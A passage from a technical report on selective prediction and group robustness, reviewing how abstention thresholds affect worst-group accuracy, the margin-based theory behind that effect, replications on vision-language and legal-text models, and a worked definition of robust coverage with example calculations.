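The researchers changed the training data, network design or training procedure and recorded the effect on each measure, which is closer to a causal test than correlating the measures across finished models. Almost every change improved only one measure. For instance, training on slightly edited copies of images affected accuracy on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

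In SubpopBench, improving one measure could make another worse. CSET, by contrast, concludes that developers might combine several changes, each fixing one weakness without harming the rest. But a weakness nobody measures will probably remain. The five measures don't include worst-group accuracy, so a model could improve on all of them and still fail on the same small group.

Pre-training was the main exception. Models pre-trained on other data scored over 10% higher on a combined reliability score than models trained from scratch, mostly because they were more robust. CSET says pre-training improved all five reliability measures, but also reports that it slightly reduced one of them, accuracy on familiar data. Pre-training on images paired with text gave the best results.

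SubpopBench partly supports this for worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues varied the pre-training data for one network design, a vision transformer, and then applied standard training. The pre-training datasets included ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K, which contain labelled photographs, and SWAG, which contains Instagram pictures with their hashtags. NICO++ tests recognition of objects in unfamiliar contexts.

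| Pre-training data | Waterbirds | CheXpert | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1.2 million images) | 51.2% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-21K (a larger version) | 69.9% | 47.5% | 48.0% |
| SWAG (3.6 billion images) | 82.7% | 48.7% | 50.0% |
| CLIP (400 million images with text) | 40.4% | 42.2% | 33.3% |

More labelled images helped on all three datasets, but most of the improvement on CheXpert and NICO++ came from the first increase. CLIP's pre-training used far more images than ImageNet-1K pre-training, yet gave lower worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. This kind of pre-training did best on CSET's combined score but was the worst of these four on Waterbirds, at least when followed by standard training.

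## Experiments with abstention: who benefits when a model declines to answer

If a model makes most of its mistakes in one group, letting it skip doubtful cases ought to help that group most. The reasoning, given in a Stanford AI Lab blog post, is that abstention usually raises average accuracy, so the model must be skipping wrong answers more often than right ones. Wrong answers are most common in the worst group, so accuracy there should rise faster than the average.

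Suppose a model is right on 95% of 900 common cases and 60% of 100 rare ones. When it abstains on low-confidence cases, it keeps 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones in each group.

| | Common cases | Rare cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong, answering everything | 855 and 45 | 60 and 40 | 915 and 85 |
| Right and wrong, after abstaining | 684 and 18 | 48 and 16 | 732 and 34 |
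| Accuracy, answering everything | 95.0% | 60.0% | 91.5% |
| Accuracy, after abstaining | 97.4% | 75.0% | 95.6% |

The rare group gains 15 points and the common group gains 2.4. These gains depend on the threshold filtering out mistakes equally well in both groups, which often doesn't happen with real models.

### The five-dataset study

Jones and colleagues tested the expectation on CelebA, Waterbirds, CivilComments, CheXpert and MultiNLI. They used standard training, took confidence from the softmax probability, and raised the threshold step by step. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. Worst-group accuracy behaved differently:

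- On CelebA it fell. Within the worst group, the model's more confident answers were more likely to be wrong.
- On Waterbirds, CheXpert and CivilComments it rose at some coverages and fell at others. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, it never gained more than 10 points until coverage was so low that the estimates became noisy.
- On MultiNLI it rose slowly. Going from full coverage to 50% took the worst group from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

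On MultiNLI, abstention cut the next-worst group's error rate by almost four-fifths but the worst group's by less than a third. Both groups improved, but the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

The CheXpert result matters most in practice. The worst group is patients who have fluid around the lung but no support device, and who may therefore be undiagnosed. The usual argument for abstention is that a doctor will look at whatever the model skips, but the model doesn't skip such a patient if it confidently reports no fluid.

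Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with Monte Carlo dropout as the confidence score. They found the same pattern but slightly worse results, including a larger drop on the worst Waterbirds group.

### Comparing with a fair share

A group can gain from abstention and still get less than its share of the benefit. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each model with two hypothetical ones that match its numbers of right and wrong answers at every threshold, and therefore its average accuracy and coverage.

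The group-agnostic reference picks its right answers at random from everything the model would have got right, and its wrong answers at random from everything it would have got wrong. Let $C(\tau)$ and $I(\tau)$ be the shares of all cases that the model answers correctly and incorrectly at threshold $\tau$, with $C_g$ and $I_g$ the same shares within group $g$. The reference accuracy for the group is

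$$\tilde{A}_g(\tau) = \frac{C_g(0)\,\frac{C(\tau)}{C(0)}}{C_g(0)\,\frac{C(\tau)}{C(0)} + I_g(0)\,\frac{I(\tau)}{I(0)}}$$

The table above follows this rule, so 75% is the reference accuracy for its rare group.

The "Robin Hood" reference is the best case for the worst group. It drops wrong answers from whichever group is currently least accurate and right answers from whichever is most accurate. With the same totals of 732 right and 34 wrong answers, it could keep all 60 right answers in the rare group and only 3 of the wrong ones, bringing both groups to about 95% accuracy.

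Neither reference could be used in practice, because both require knowing the true labels, but they are useful for comparison. On the worst group, softmax confidence fell substantially short of even the group-agnostic reference, which Jones and colleagues describe as the least one might hope for.

### Confident mistakes and the margin

The explanation lies in how confident the model is when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues define the margin of a case as the model's confidence if the answer is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. A confident mistake therefore has a large negative margin. At threshold $\tau$, the model is right on cases with margins of at least $\tau$, wrong on those at or below $-\tau$, and silent on those in between. If $F(x)$ is the share of cases with a margin below $x$, selective accuracy is

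$$A_F(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

In all five datasets, the worst group's margins lay further to the left than the average, with many confident mistakes.

The table shows the effect for four imaginary groups whose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Mean margin | Accuracy, answering everything | Coverage at $\tau = 1$ | Accuracy at $\tau = 1$ | Accuracy at $\tau = 2$ |
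|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 52.3% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 33.2% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 33.2% | 31.8% | 23.4% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 52.3% | 4.4% | 0.8% |

Abstention raises accuracy for groups that start above 50% and lowers it for groups that start below. The first and last groups have the same coverage, so counting abstentions would not reveal that the model is nearly always wrong about one of them.

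A shortcut can produce the result in the last row. In Park and colleagues' model of core and spurious features, a minority group's mean margin is half the core term minus half the spurious term. If the core term is 4 and the spurious term is 6, the mean margin is −1.

Jones and colleagues prove that this split at 50% holds for any symmetric margin distribution with a property they call left-log-concavity. A distribution with mean $\mu$ has this property if the logarithm of $F$ is concave to the left of the mean, so that

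$$F(tx + (1-t)y) \geq F(x)^t\, F(y)^{1-t} \qquad \text{for all } x, y \leq \mu \text{ and } 0 \leq t \leq 1$$

Each equal step to the left of the mean removes at least as large a proportion of the remaining tail as the step before. For a normal distribution, 50% of cases lie below the mean, 15.9% lie more than one standard deviation below it, and 2.3% lie more than two. The first step removes about two-thirds of the tail, and the second removes about six-sevenths of what remains.

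If such a distribution is symmetric, then under the theorem selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises when accuracy before any abstention is at least 50%, and never rises when it is lower. The right answers that remain are in the tail above $\tau$, and the wrong answers that remain are in the tail below $-\tau$. When accuracy before abstention is above 50%, the centre of the distribution is positive, so $-\tau$ is further from the centre than $\tau$. The remaining wrong answers are therefore further out in their tail, and raising the threshold removes a larger proportion of them. Below 50%, the right answers are further out, so raising the threshold removes a larger proportion of those instead.

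The theorem is consistent with the results on CelebA, where, before any abstention, worst-group accuracy is below 50% and average accuracy is far above it. It may also explain why abstention seemed so dependable in earlier studies that mostly measured average accuracy, which is usually high from the start.

The result fits the other datasets less well. Jones and colleagues extend it to skewed distributions, but only when the skew pushes accuracy in the direction it was already moving. On Waterbirds and CheXpert, the worst group starts above 50% accuracy and its margins are skewed towards confident mistakes, so the theorem does not apply. Accuracy in these groups first rose and then fell.

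Some of those confident mistakes on Waterbirds may be label errors. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found land birds labelled as waterbirds and pictures that contained both kinds. After they corrected the dataset, standard training reached 80.8% accuracy on the worst group, compared with the 60.0% reported by Sagawa and colleagues. Differences in training could explain part of that rise, but a good model that confidently identifies a mislabelled bird correctly is scored as wrong.

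### Why improvement still falls short

Starting above 50% isn't enough for a group to keep up with the group-agnostic reference. Jones and colleagues derive a condition that must hold for the worst group to match or beat it at every threshold. If $f$ is the density of margins, $A$ is accuracy before abstention, and both the worst group and the rest start above 50%, the condition is

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \leq \frac{1 - A_{\text{others}}}{1 - A_{\text{worst}}}$$

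The left side compares how frequent very uncertain cases are in the two groups. These are the first cases a model skips when the threshold rises from zero. In the opening example, the error rates are 5% and 40%, so very uncertain cases would have to be at least eight times as frequent in the rare group as in the common one. This condition is harder to satisfy when the original accuracy gap is larger, and simulated mixtures of normal distributions rarely satisfied it.

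If the two distributions have the same log-concave shape and differ only in position, the worst group does no better than the reference at any threshold. CheXpert comes close to this case, and its worst group was well below the reference throughout.

### Starting from a fairer model

Because the problem stems from unequal accuracy across groups, Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments on models trained with group DRO, which had much smaller accuracy gaps at full coverage. Worst-group accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the rate of the group-agnostic reference, although small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert.

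Two MultiNLI groups were exceptions at very low coverage. They lost accuracy when the model answered about 20% of cases overall and fewer than 1% of the cases in those groups. The researchers inspected the 20 examples from the two groups on which the model was most confident and found that 17 had the wrong label.

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee this improvement, because two groups can have the same accuracy but different margins. Group DRO happened to make the margins similar too. The method needs group labels for the training data, so it can't help a group that nobody has identified.

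### A replication on vision-language models

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, ran a similar test, without further training, on three general-purpose models that match images with text: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION data, and SigLIP. On Waterbirds, the models chose either among 200 species names, which the researchers grouped into waterbirds and landbirds, or between the words "waterbird" and "landbird".

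Their main confidence score is the winning category's lead over the runner-up. They call this the margin, but "lead" is clearer here because, unlike Jones and colleagues' margin, it is never negative. The table shows the results when they reduced target coverage from 90% to 70%.

| Names used | Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | OpenAI CLIP | 87.4% → 93.1% | 69.4% → 76.0% |
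| Species | LAION CLIP | 90.0% → 95.0% | 70.0% → 78.6% |
| Species | SigLIP | 97.2% → 99.3% | 93.3% → 96.5% |
| Two classes | OpenAI CLIP | 72.1% → 75.4% | 42.8% → 39.2% |
| Two classes | LAION CLIP | 62.8% → 65.3% | 27.0% → 21.4% |

This closely matches the split at 50%. With the same image model and the same birds, abstention helped or hurt the worst group depending on which names the model chose from. Even where abstention helped, the benefit was usually uneven. In five of the six combinations of model and names, the worst group's error rate at 80% target coverage was clearly above the group-agnostic reference. For example, OpenAI CLIP's worst-group error rate with species names was 28.1%, compared with a reference of 22.7%.

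Some groups also got fewer answers. With species names and a target of 80%, coverage in the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. To find out why, Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto different backgrounds. Switching the background between land and water changed the lead 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type. Apparent confidence about the bird therefore depends partly on whether the background matches it.

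When the researchers used the winning category's score as the confidence score, without subtracting the runner-up's, the coverage shortfall on this dataset dropped to between 4 and 6 points. But overall error rose by about 2 points, and worst-group error showed no clear change.

That fix failed on NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, where it raised error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points. With OpenAI CLIP, it was no better than mixing random numbers into the original score, which also evens out coverage by making abstention more arbitrary. With either score, the worst context's error was not clearly above the group-agnostic reference. The damage on Waterbirds may therefore depend on that dataset's unusually strong link between object and background, and a developer can't assume that a score that is fairer on one dataset will be fairer on another.

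### Legal texts and language models

Santosh and Chowdhury (2025), in *Fairness Beyond Performance*, looked for similar differences in legal text. Their models predict outcomes or topics for cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the supreme courts of the United States, Switzerland and China. They grouped cases by attributes such as the applicant's age, the region or the area of law. They used small BERT-type models, so the results may not carry over to today's large language models.

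One of their measures, refinement, is the percentage of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the wrong answer has the higher confidence. A score of 0 is perfect, and 50 is no better than chance.

| Cases | Group | Macro-F1 | Refinement (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court | Central and eastern European defendant states | 50.3 | 10.3 |
| European Court | Other European defendant states | 43.8 | 27.6 |
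| US Supreme Court | Respondent is a public entity | 81.5 | 16.3 |
| US Supreme Court | Respondent is a facility | 89.1 | 26.0 |
| Swiss Supreme Court | Civil law | 70.1 | 18.5 |
| Swiss Supreme Court | Public law | 56.5 | 33.3 |

(Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results over the labels.)

In the European and Swiss cases, the model's confidence is less informative for the group with worse predictions. The pattern is reversed in the American cases, where the model is most accurate on disputes involving facilities but its confidence is least useful there for separating right answers from wrong ones. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore miss some groups that gain little from abstention.

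Santosh and Chowdhury conclude that methods meant to reduce bias, including group DRO, frequently widen gaps in reliability. This seems to conflict with Jones and colleagues' results, but part of Santosh and Chowdhury's evidence is hard to interpret because their other reliability measure, the area under the curve of error against coverage, seems to grow with group size. In the Chinese data, it is 12.5 times larger for men than for women, and the training data include 11.5 times as many men as women. Yet the two groups have nearly the same macro-F1 and refinement.

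Refinement doesn't have this problem, and group DRO looks better on that measure. The paper reports that group DRO narrowed the refinement gap for at least six of the ten attributes, although in some cases overall refinement got worse. None of the methods helped for Swiss areas of law or Chinese regions. Training the models first on legal text improved both predictions and confidence more consistently than any of the bias-reduction methods.

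Large language models can also abstain by saying so, without a numerical threshold. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines models that guess voters' race or ethnicity from their names. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only 50.5% of voters and was right on about 89% of those. When pyethnicity, a specialised tool, labelled the same share of voters, keeping its most confident guesses, it was right on 94.1%. Another tool, WRU, reached 88.4%. Much of the language model's apparent accuracy came from declining half the cases. Even at equal coverage, the tools may have labelled different people, so this comparison doesn't show whether each group was served equally well.

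Controlling errors in each group separately has a drawback too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that keeps the error rate in every group within a chosen limit, set at 10% in the experiments. According to the paper, a group with a high error rate will then get fewer answers.

Whether a group is harmed when a model answers less often for its members depends on what happens to the skipped cases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so a person will more often decide their cases without seeing the model's prediction. This could protect them from a bad model, but it could also mean longer waits or decisions by someone with biases of their own.

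### Abstention when the data change

The experiments so far mostly used test data from the same source as the training data. To study what shift does to abstention, Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare a model with an ideal version of itself that makes the same predictions but skips every wrong answer before it skips any right one. If accuracy at full coverage is $a$, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is

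$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a, c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \leq a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

The hypothetical X-ray model from the first section has 90% accuracy when it answers every case and 95% accuracy when it answers only 80% of them. The ideal accuracy at that coverage is 100%, so the model falls 5 points short.

Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to five sources: labels that nobody could predict with certainty, a model too simple for the task, confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order, small samples, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and shifts in the data. Recalibration, a common remedy, adjusts a model's confidence scores to reduce calibration error, but if it keeps all cases in the same order, the model still answers the same ones at any given coverage. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset, a widely used form of recalibration made the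 scores more accurate but left the shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does change the order, reduced the shortfall most.

They then tested the models on increasingly corrupted photographs and on Camelyon17 tissue images from a different hospital. The accuracy–coverage curve dropped further below its ideal as the shift grew. They conclude that abstention no longer picks out the easy cases.

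The curves alone don't quite establish that. At any coverage below its full-coverage accuracy, a model that abstained at random would fall 5 points short of the ideal if that accuracy were 95%, and 30 points short if it were 70%. The shortfall can therefore grow because accuracy has dropped, even if confidence is no worse at ordering the cases. Either way, a threshold that gave high accuracy on familiar data may let through many more mistakes on new data.

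In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) propose two confidence scores for shifted data, covering both inputs that look different from the training data and inputs from categories absent from it. They report that these scores are more effective and reliable than existing ones. One score is the difference between the network's two largest raw outputs, before the softmax step.

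Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the model's answer is right and that it is wrong. The best possible score is then

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c$ and $p_w$ describe how likely an input like $x$ is among the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Any score that puts cases in the same order is equally good. Nobody knows these two quantities exactly, so Heng and Soh estimate them from distances inside the network. An input scores highly if its representation is close to training examples the model classified correctly and far from those it misclassified. They also combine this distance score with ordinary confidence, and report consistent improvements over earlier methods on shifted images and text.

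The estimate needs misclassified training examples, and some networks, such as Sagawa and colleagues' on Waterbirds, misclassify hardly any. A developer would then need a separate labelled set. The mistakes a model makes after a shift may also differ from its mistakes in training.

Neither method is designed to treat groups equally. The best score in the Neyman–Pearson sense accepts the fewest wrong answers overall for a given share of right answers rejected, but those wrong answers can still be concentrated in one group. Liang and colleagues recommend the lead for shifted data, but the same score produced the uneven coverage in Sahoo and colleagues' Waterbirds tests.

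### Making confidence mean the same in each group

A more direct remedy is to make a given level of confidence equally trustworthy in every group. *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* does this for tasks with two labels, 0 and 1. If $R$ is the model's predicted probability of label 1 and $D$ is an attribute such as gender, the requirement is

$$P(Y = 1 \mid R = r,\, D = a) = r \qquad \text{for every value } a$$

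Among men with a score of 80%, 80% should have label 1, and the same should hold among women. The paper proves that when this holds at every score, raising the threshold never lowers a group's accuracy on the cases the model answers. Because the share of right answers at each confidence level equals that confidence, a group's selective accuracy is the average confidence of its answered cases, and raising the threshold removes the lowest values from that average.

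To get closer to this condition, the method trains a separate predictor for each group on top of shared features. It penalises the features if a group's own predictor does better than one from a randomly chosen group. When the penalty reaches zero, knowing the group adds no information about the label beyond what the features already provide.

The table compares the results with standard training and group DRO. Accuracy area summarises average accuracy over all coverages, and precision gap does the same for the difference in precision between the two groups. Adult is a census dataset used to predict income.

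| Dataset | Measure | Standard training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy area | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.887 |
| | Precision gap | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
| CelebA | Accuracy area | 0.852 | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| | Precision gap | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| CivilComments | Accuracy area | 0.888 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| | Precision gap | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| CheXpert | Accuracy area | 0.929 | 0.933 | 0.934 |
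| | Precision gap | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

Sufficiency gave the smallest precision gap on all four datasets, but its lead over group DRO is small on CelebA and CivilComments, and the paper reports no measure of spread. On Adult, it lowered accuracy considerably. The gain over the standard model on CelebA may be exaggerated because that model looks weak. Standard training usually reaches about 95% accuracy on CelebA before any abstention.

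A more basic limit is that the theorem's guarantee covers men and women, but not blond men. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 men have a 2% predicted probability of being blond and the other 100 have a 60% probability. If these figures are exactly right, 18 of the 900 and 60 of the 100 are blond. A model that classifies all 1,000 is right about 94.2% of them, and about 60 of the 78 blond men, or 77%. With a 90% confidence threshold, it classifies only the 900. Its accuracy for men rises to 98%, as the theorem guarantees, but its accuracy for blond men falls to zero, because it is wrong about all 18 it still classifies.

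The paper's precision results therefore can't replace worst-group accuracy as measured by Jones and colleagues, who define groups partly by the true label. The method also requires the group of each training example, as group DRO does.

### Answering only when two models agree

MaskTune, which retrains a network after hiding the parts of each image it relied on most, can also be used to abstain without group labels. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues keep both the original and retrained networks, and answer only when the two agree. If one network recognises cows by the grass and the other by the animal, they should disagree about a cow on a beach.

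They prove a version of this for linear models with more features than training examples. Let $s$ be the hidden feature and $z$ the remaining features. In the training data, some weights $\beta$ predict $s$ perfectly, so that $s = \beta^\top z$. If training always finds the smallest weights that fit, the models trained with and without $s$ agree on a new case exactly when $s = \beta^\top z$ holds there too. Disagreement is therefore a sign that a relationship from the training data no longer holds, as happens when a shortcut fails.

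Requiring exact agreement gives no control over coverage, so in practice MaskTune multiplies the two networks' probabilities for a category and answers if the product is high enough. Two probabilities of 90% give 81%, while 99% and 60% give about 59%. With thresholds set for 90% coverage, MaskTune's error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was 4.7%, compared with 6.5% for softmax confidence. On house numbers (SVHN), both methods had an error rate of 1.0% after rounding, and on pictures of cats and dogs MaskTune's was 1.9% against 2.3%. MaskTune was also more accurate at full coverage on all three datasets, so better predictions account for some of the improvement.

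None of these datasets was built around a known shortcut, and Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report no abstention results by group. They tested MaskTune on Waterbirds and CelebA, but only with the model answering every case. The idea could also fail if hiding part of an image leaves another shortcut in view, because two networks relying on different parts of the same background may agree on a wrong answer. If it works as intended on Waterbirds, the two networks will disagree about many waterbirds on land. The model would then make fewer confident mistakes about these birds, mainly because it would seldom classify them.

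## Robust coverage: definition, calculation and limits

A model that avoids mistakes about waterbirds on land by seldom classifying them isn't much use for those birds. Robust coverage therefore measures how many cases a model can answer while staying accurate enough in every group.

The term "robust coverage" has no settled definition in research on selective prediction. This report uses one possible precise definition, which extends an older measure, coverage at a required accuracy. The term can also be confused with prediction-set coverage. *Robust Validation* (2020), for example, presents methods for maintaining prediction-set coverage when the data shift.

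### Coverage at a required accuracy

A hospital may know what error rate it can tolerate before it knows how many cases it will have to pass to doctors. Coverage at a required accuracy starts from that tolerance and asks how much the model can answer. As *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) recounts, Geifman and El-Yaniv reported a result of this kind in 2017. Their image classifier reached a 2% error rate on ImageNet while answering 60% of cases. (This was top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the true category is missing from the model's five best guesses.)

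Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, applied the measure to test data that came partly from a different source than the training data. They trained the language model BERT to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset, then tested it on an equal mix of new SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as one based on news articles or trivia.

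They also trained a calibrator, a small separate model that predicts whether an answer is right from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and a third dataset, different from the one in the test, because a developer can usually collect some unfamiliar questions but not the exact ones that users will ask. The table shows averages over 20 combinations of datasets.

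| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Softmax confidence, with BERT also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ordering of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row shows the ideal described earlier, in which the model skips every wrong answer before any right one. BERT gets about 59.9% of the mixed questions right, so its ideal coverage at 80% accuracy is 59.9% divided by 0.8, or 74.9%. The calibrator closed about 29% of the gap between softmax confidence's coverage and the ideal at the 80% target, but only 18% at the 90% target.

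Raw confidence did poorly because the same confidence corresponded to different accuracy on the two kinds of question. When BERT gave its answer a probability of 60%, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets. A threshold that suits one kind is therefore too strict or too lenient for the other. When Kamath and colleagues tested on SQuAD alone, or on unfamiliar questions alone, the calibrator had almost no advantage over raw confidence.

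The 80% requirement applies to the mixture, so it doesn't guarantee 80% accuracy on the unfamiliar half. At the calibrator's coverage, the system answers about 4,488 of the 8,000 test questions and gets 3,590 right. If 3,000 of those answers were to SQuAD questions and 2,700 of them were right, accuracy on the other 1,488 would be only about 60%, even though the system met its target.

### Requiring the accuracy in every group

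Robust coverage applies the same requirement to each group separately. Let $c(\tau)$ be the share of all cases the model answers at threshold $\tau$, and let $A_g(\tau)$ be its accuracy on the answered cases in group $g$. For a target accuracy $t$,

$$\text{robust coverage}(t) = \max\big\{\,c(\tau) : A_g(\tau) \geq t \text{ for every group } g\,\big\}$$

If no threshold meets the target in every group, robust coverage is zero. A threshold also fails if the model answers no questions in some group, because its accuracy there is undefined.

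The calculation needs a labelled test set, with the group of each case, and a single pass through it:

1. Run the model on every case and record the group, the confidence and whether the answer is right.
2. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
3. Go down the list, keeping a count of answered and correct cases for each group. Add cases with equal confidence together, since no threshold can separate them.
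4. After each step, check whether every group has enough answers and an accuracy of at least $t$. If so, note the coverage.
5. Report the largest coverage noted, or zero if there is none.

The sweep should continue to the end of the list even after a group fails, because a group's accuracy can rise as the model answers more. This happens when abstention had removed mostly correct answers.

As with worst-group accuracy, splitting a group in two can only lower robust coverage or leave it unchanged.

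### Two models with the same average

Two hypothetical models are each tested on 900 cases from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. The table gives correct answers over total answers at three thresholds.

| Model | Threshold | Majority | Minority | Coverage | Accuracy overall | Accuracy in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 495/500 | 10/20 | 52% | 97.1% | 50.0% |
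| A | Medium | 730/750 | 28/50 | 80% | 94.8% | 56.0% |
| A | None | 840/900 | 60/100 | 100% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| B | High | 396/400 | 29/30 | 43% | 98.8% | 96.7% |
| B | Medium | 678/700 | 65/70 | 77% | 96.5% | 92.9% |
| B | None | 820/900 | 80/100 | 100% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

Both models have an average accuracy of 90% when they answer everything, so both have 100% coverage at a required overall accuracy of 90%. But at the same target, Model A's robust coverage is zero because its accuracy in the minority group never reaches 90%. Model B reaches 90% in that group at the medium threshold, which gives it a robust coverage of 77%.

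Worst-group accuracy also favours B, by 80% to 60%, but doesn't show how A fails. If A's confidence ordered the cases perfectly, A could keep all 900 right answers, all 60 mistakes in the majority group and 6 mistakes in the minority group. It would then answer 96.6% of cases and be at least 90% accurate in both groups. A's main problem is therefore that its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones in the minority group.

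Model B's 77% is very uncertain because it rests on only 70 minority answers. The 95% Wilson interval for 65 right out of 70 runs from about 84% to 97%, so the true minority accuracy could easily be below the 90% target. With the same accuracy on about 424 minority answers, the lower end of the interval would just reach 90%. At B's coverage and with the same mix of groups, that would take roughly 6,000 test cases instead of 1,000.

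A more cautious rule would count a threshold only if the lower end of every group's interval meets the target. B's robust coverage would then also be zero, since even a score of 29 out of 30 gives an interval with a lower end of 83%, below the target. The evidence against A is far stronger, because the upper end of its interval for the minority group is about 70% or lower at all three thresholds.

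Searching for the best threshold adds a further error, because the search can pick a threshold at which a group meets the accuracy target only by chance. A group with a true accuracy of 85% has a 40% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 answers right and so appearing to meet a 90% target. With 200 answers, that chance falls to about 3%. Selecting a threshold because of such lucky results tends to make robust coverage too high, while requiring every group to pass tends to make it too low, because an unlucky group can rule out a good threshold. Choosing the threshold on one labelled sample and measuring accuracy on another removes the upward error but not the downward one.

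### Estimates from real models

Sahoo and colleagues published enough results to estimate robust coverage for their vision-language models, although they did not calculate it themselves. The results are for three thresholds, which were meant to give coverages of 70%, 80% and 90%. In the table, the confidence score is the winning category's lead over the runner-up, and the Waterbirds results use species names. "None" means that none of the three thresholds met the target in every group. Thresholds between these might give somewhat higher figures.

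| Images | Model | Accuracy answering everything | 85% target | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | OpenAI CLIP | 84.5% | none | none | none |
| | LAION CLIP | 86.7% | none | none | none |
| | SigLIP | 93.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 70.6% |
| NICO++ | OpenAI CLIP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 69.1% | none |
| | LAION CLIP | 85.2% | 88.9% | 79.0% | none |
| | SigLIP | 90.8% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 79.0% |

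LAION CLIP can answer 79% of the NICO++ images with at least 90% accuracy in every group, but on Waterbirds it misses even the 85% target at all three thresholds. Average accuracy does not show this difference, since it is slightly higher on Waterbirds than on NICO++.

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers defined the groups. A NICO++ group contains all 60 kinds of object in one context, such as dim light, whereas a Waterbirds group contains only one kind of bird. A model could misclassify most pictures of one kind of object in dim light and still meet the target for that context.

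### Setting the threshold before or after the shift

The definition assumes that someone can see the results on the new data before choosing the threshold. Kamath and colleagues calculate their figures on the same basis, reporting the largest coverage that reaches the required accuracy on the test set itself. A developer usually has to choose the threshold earlier, using familiar data.

Suppose the X-ray model from the first section, which answers 80% of cases with 95% accuracy, is used at a second hospital. With the same threshold, it might answer 700 of 1,000 cases and get 616 right, which is 88% and misses the 95% target. A higher threshold might have given 475 right out of 500, so coverage at 95% accuracy is 50% at the second hospital if the threshold is chosen with hindsight.

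Robust coverage calculated with a threshold chosen in hindsight is useful for comparing confidence scores, because it shows the coverage they make possible. It is too optimistic as a forecast for a model whose threshold nobody will adjust. For such a model, it is better to fix the threshold first, then report the resulting coverage and accuracy in each group.

Even coverage can differ from its intended level. Sahoo and colleagues set thresholds on separate images without using the images' labels, and most coverages on the test images were within 3 percentage points of the target. This was a fairly easy test, because the two sets of images were similar. Koh and colleagues caution that intended abstention rates are hard to maintain when the data shift, and that confidence estimates can drift over time.

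When a developer has several possible shifts in mind, such as five hospitals that might buy the model, each shift can play the part of a group. The hospitals are alternatives, however, so adding up their coverages makes little sense. A more suitable version takes the lowest coverage under any of the shifts:

$$\max_{\tau}\, \min_{s}\, c_s(\tau) \quad \text{subject to } A_s(\tau) \geq t \text{ for every shift } s$$

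where $c_s$ and $A_s$ are coverage and selective accuracy under shift $s$. This could be applied to the test in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which used five levels of image corruption. The most severe level would probably decide the result.

### Total coverage or the lowest group's coverage

Model B answers 77% of cases at its medium threshold (77.8% of the majority and 70% of the minority). If minority cases rose from 10% to half of all cases, total coverage would fall to 73.9%. It cannot fall below 70% under any mix of the two groups, provided the cases within each group stay the same. The lowest group's coverage is therefore a lower bound on total coverage under subpopulation shift, just as worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy.

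The two versions can rank confidence scores differently. For SigLIP on Waterbirds with a 90% target, total coverage is nearly the same whether confidence is measured by the lead over the runner-up (90.0%) or by the winning category's own score (91.4%). Coverage of the least-answered group differs more, at 78.8% with the lead and 87.2% with the winning score. On NICO++, the lead is better on both versions, with 89.2% total coverage and 83.5% in the least-answered context, against 80.4% and 75.1% with the winning score.

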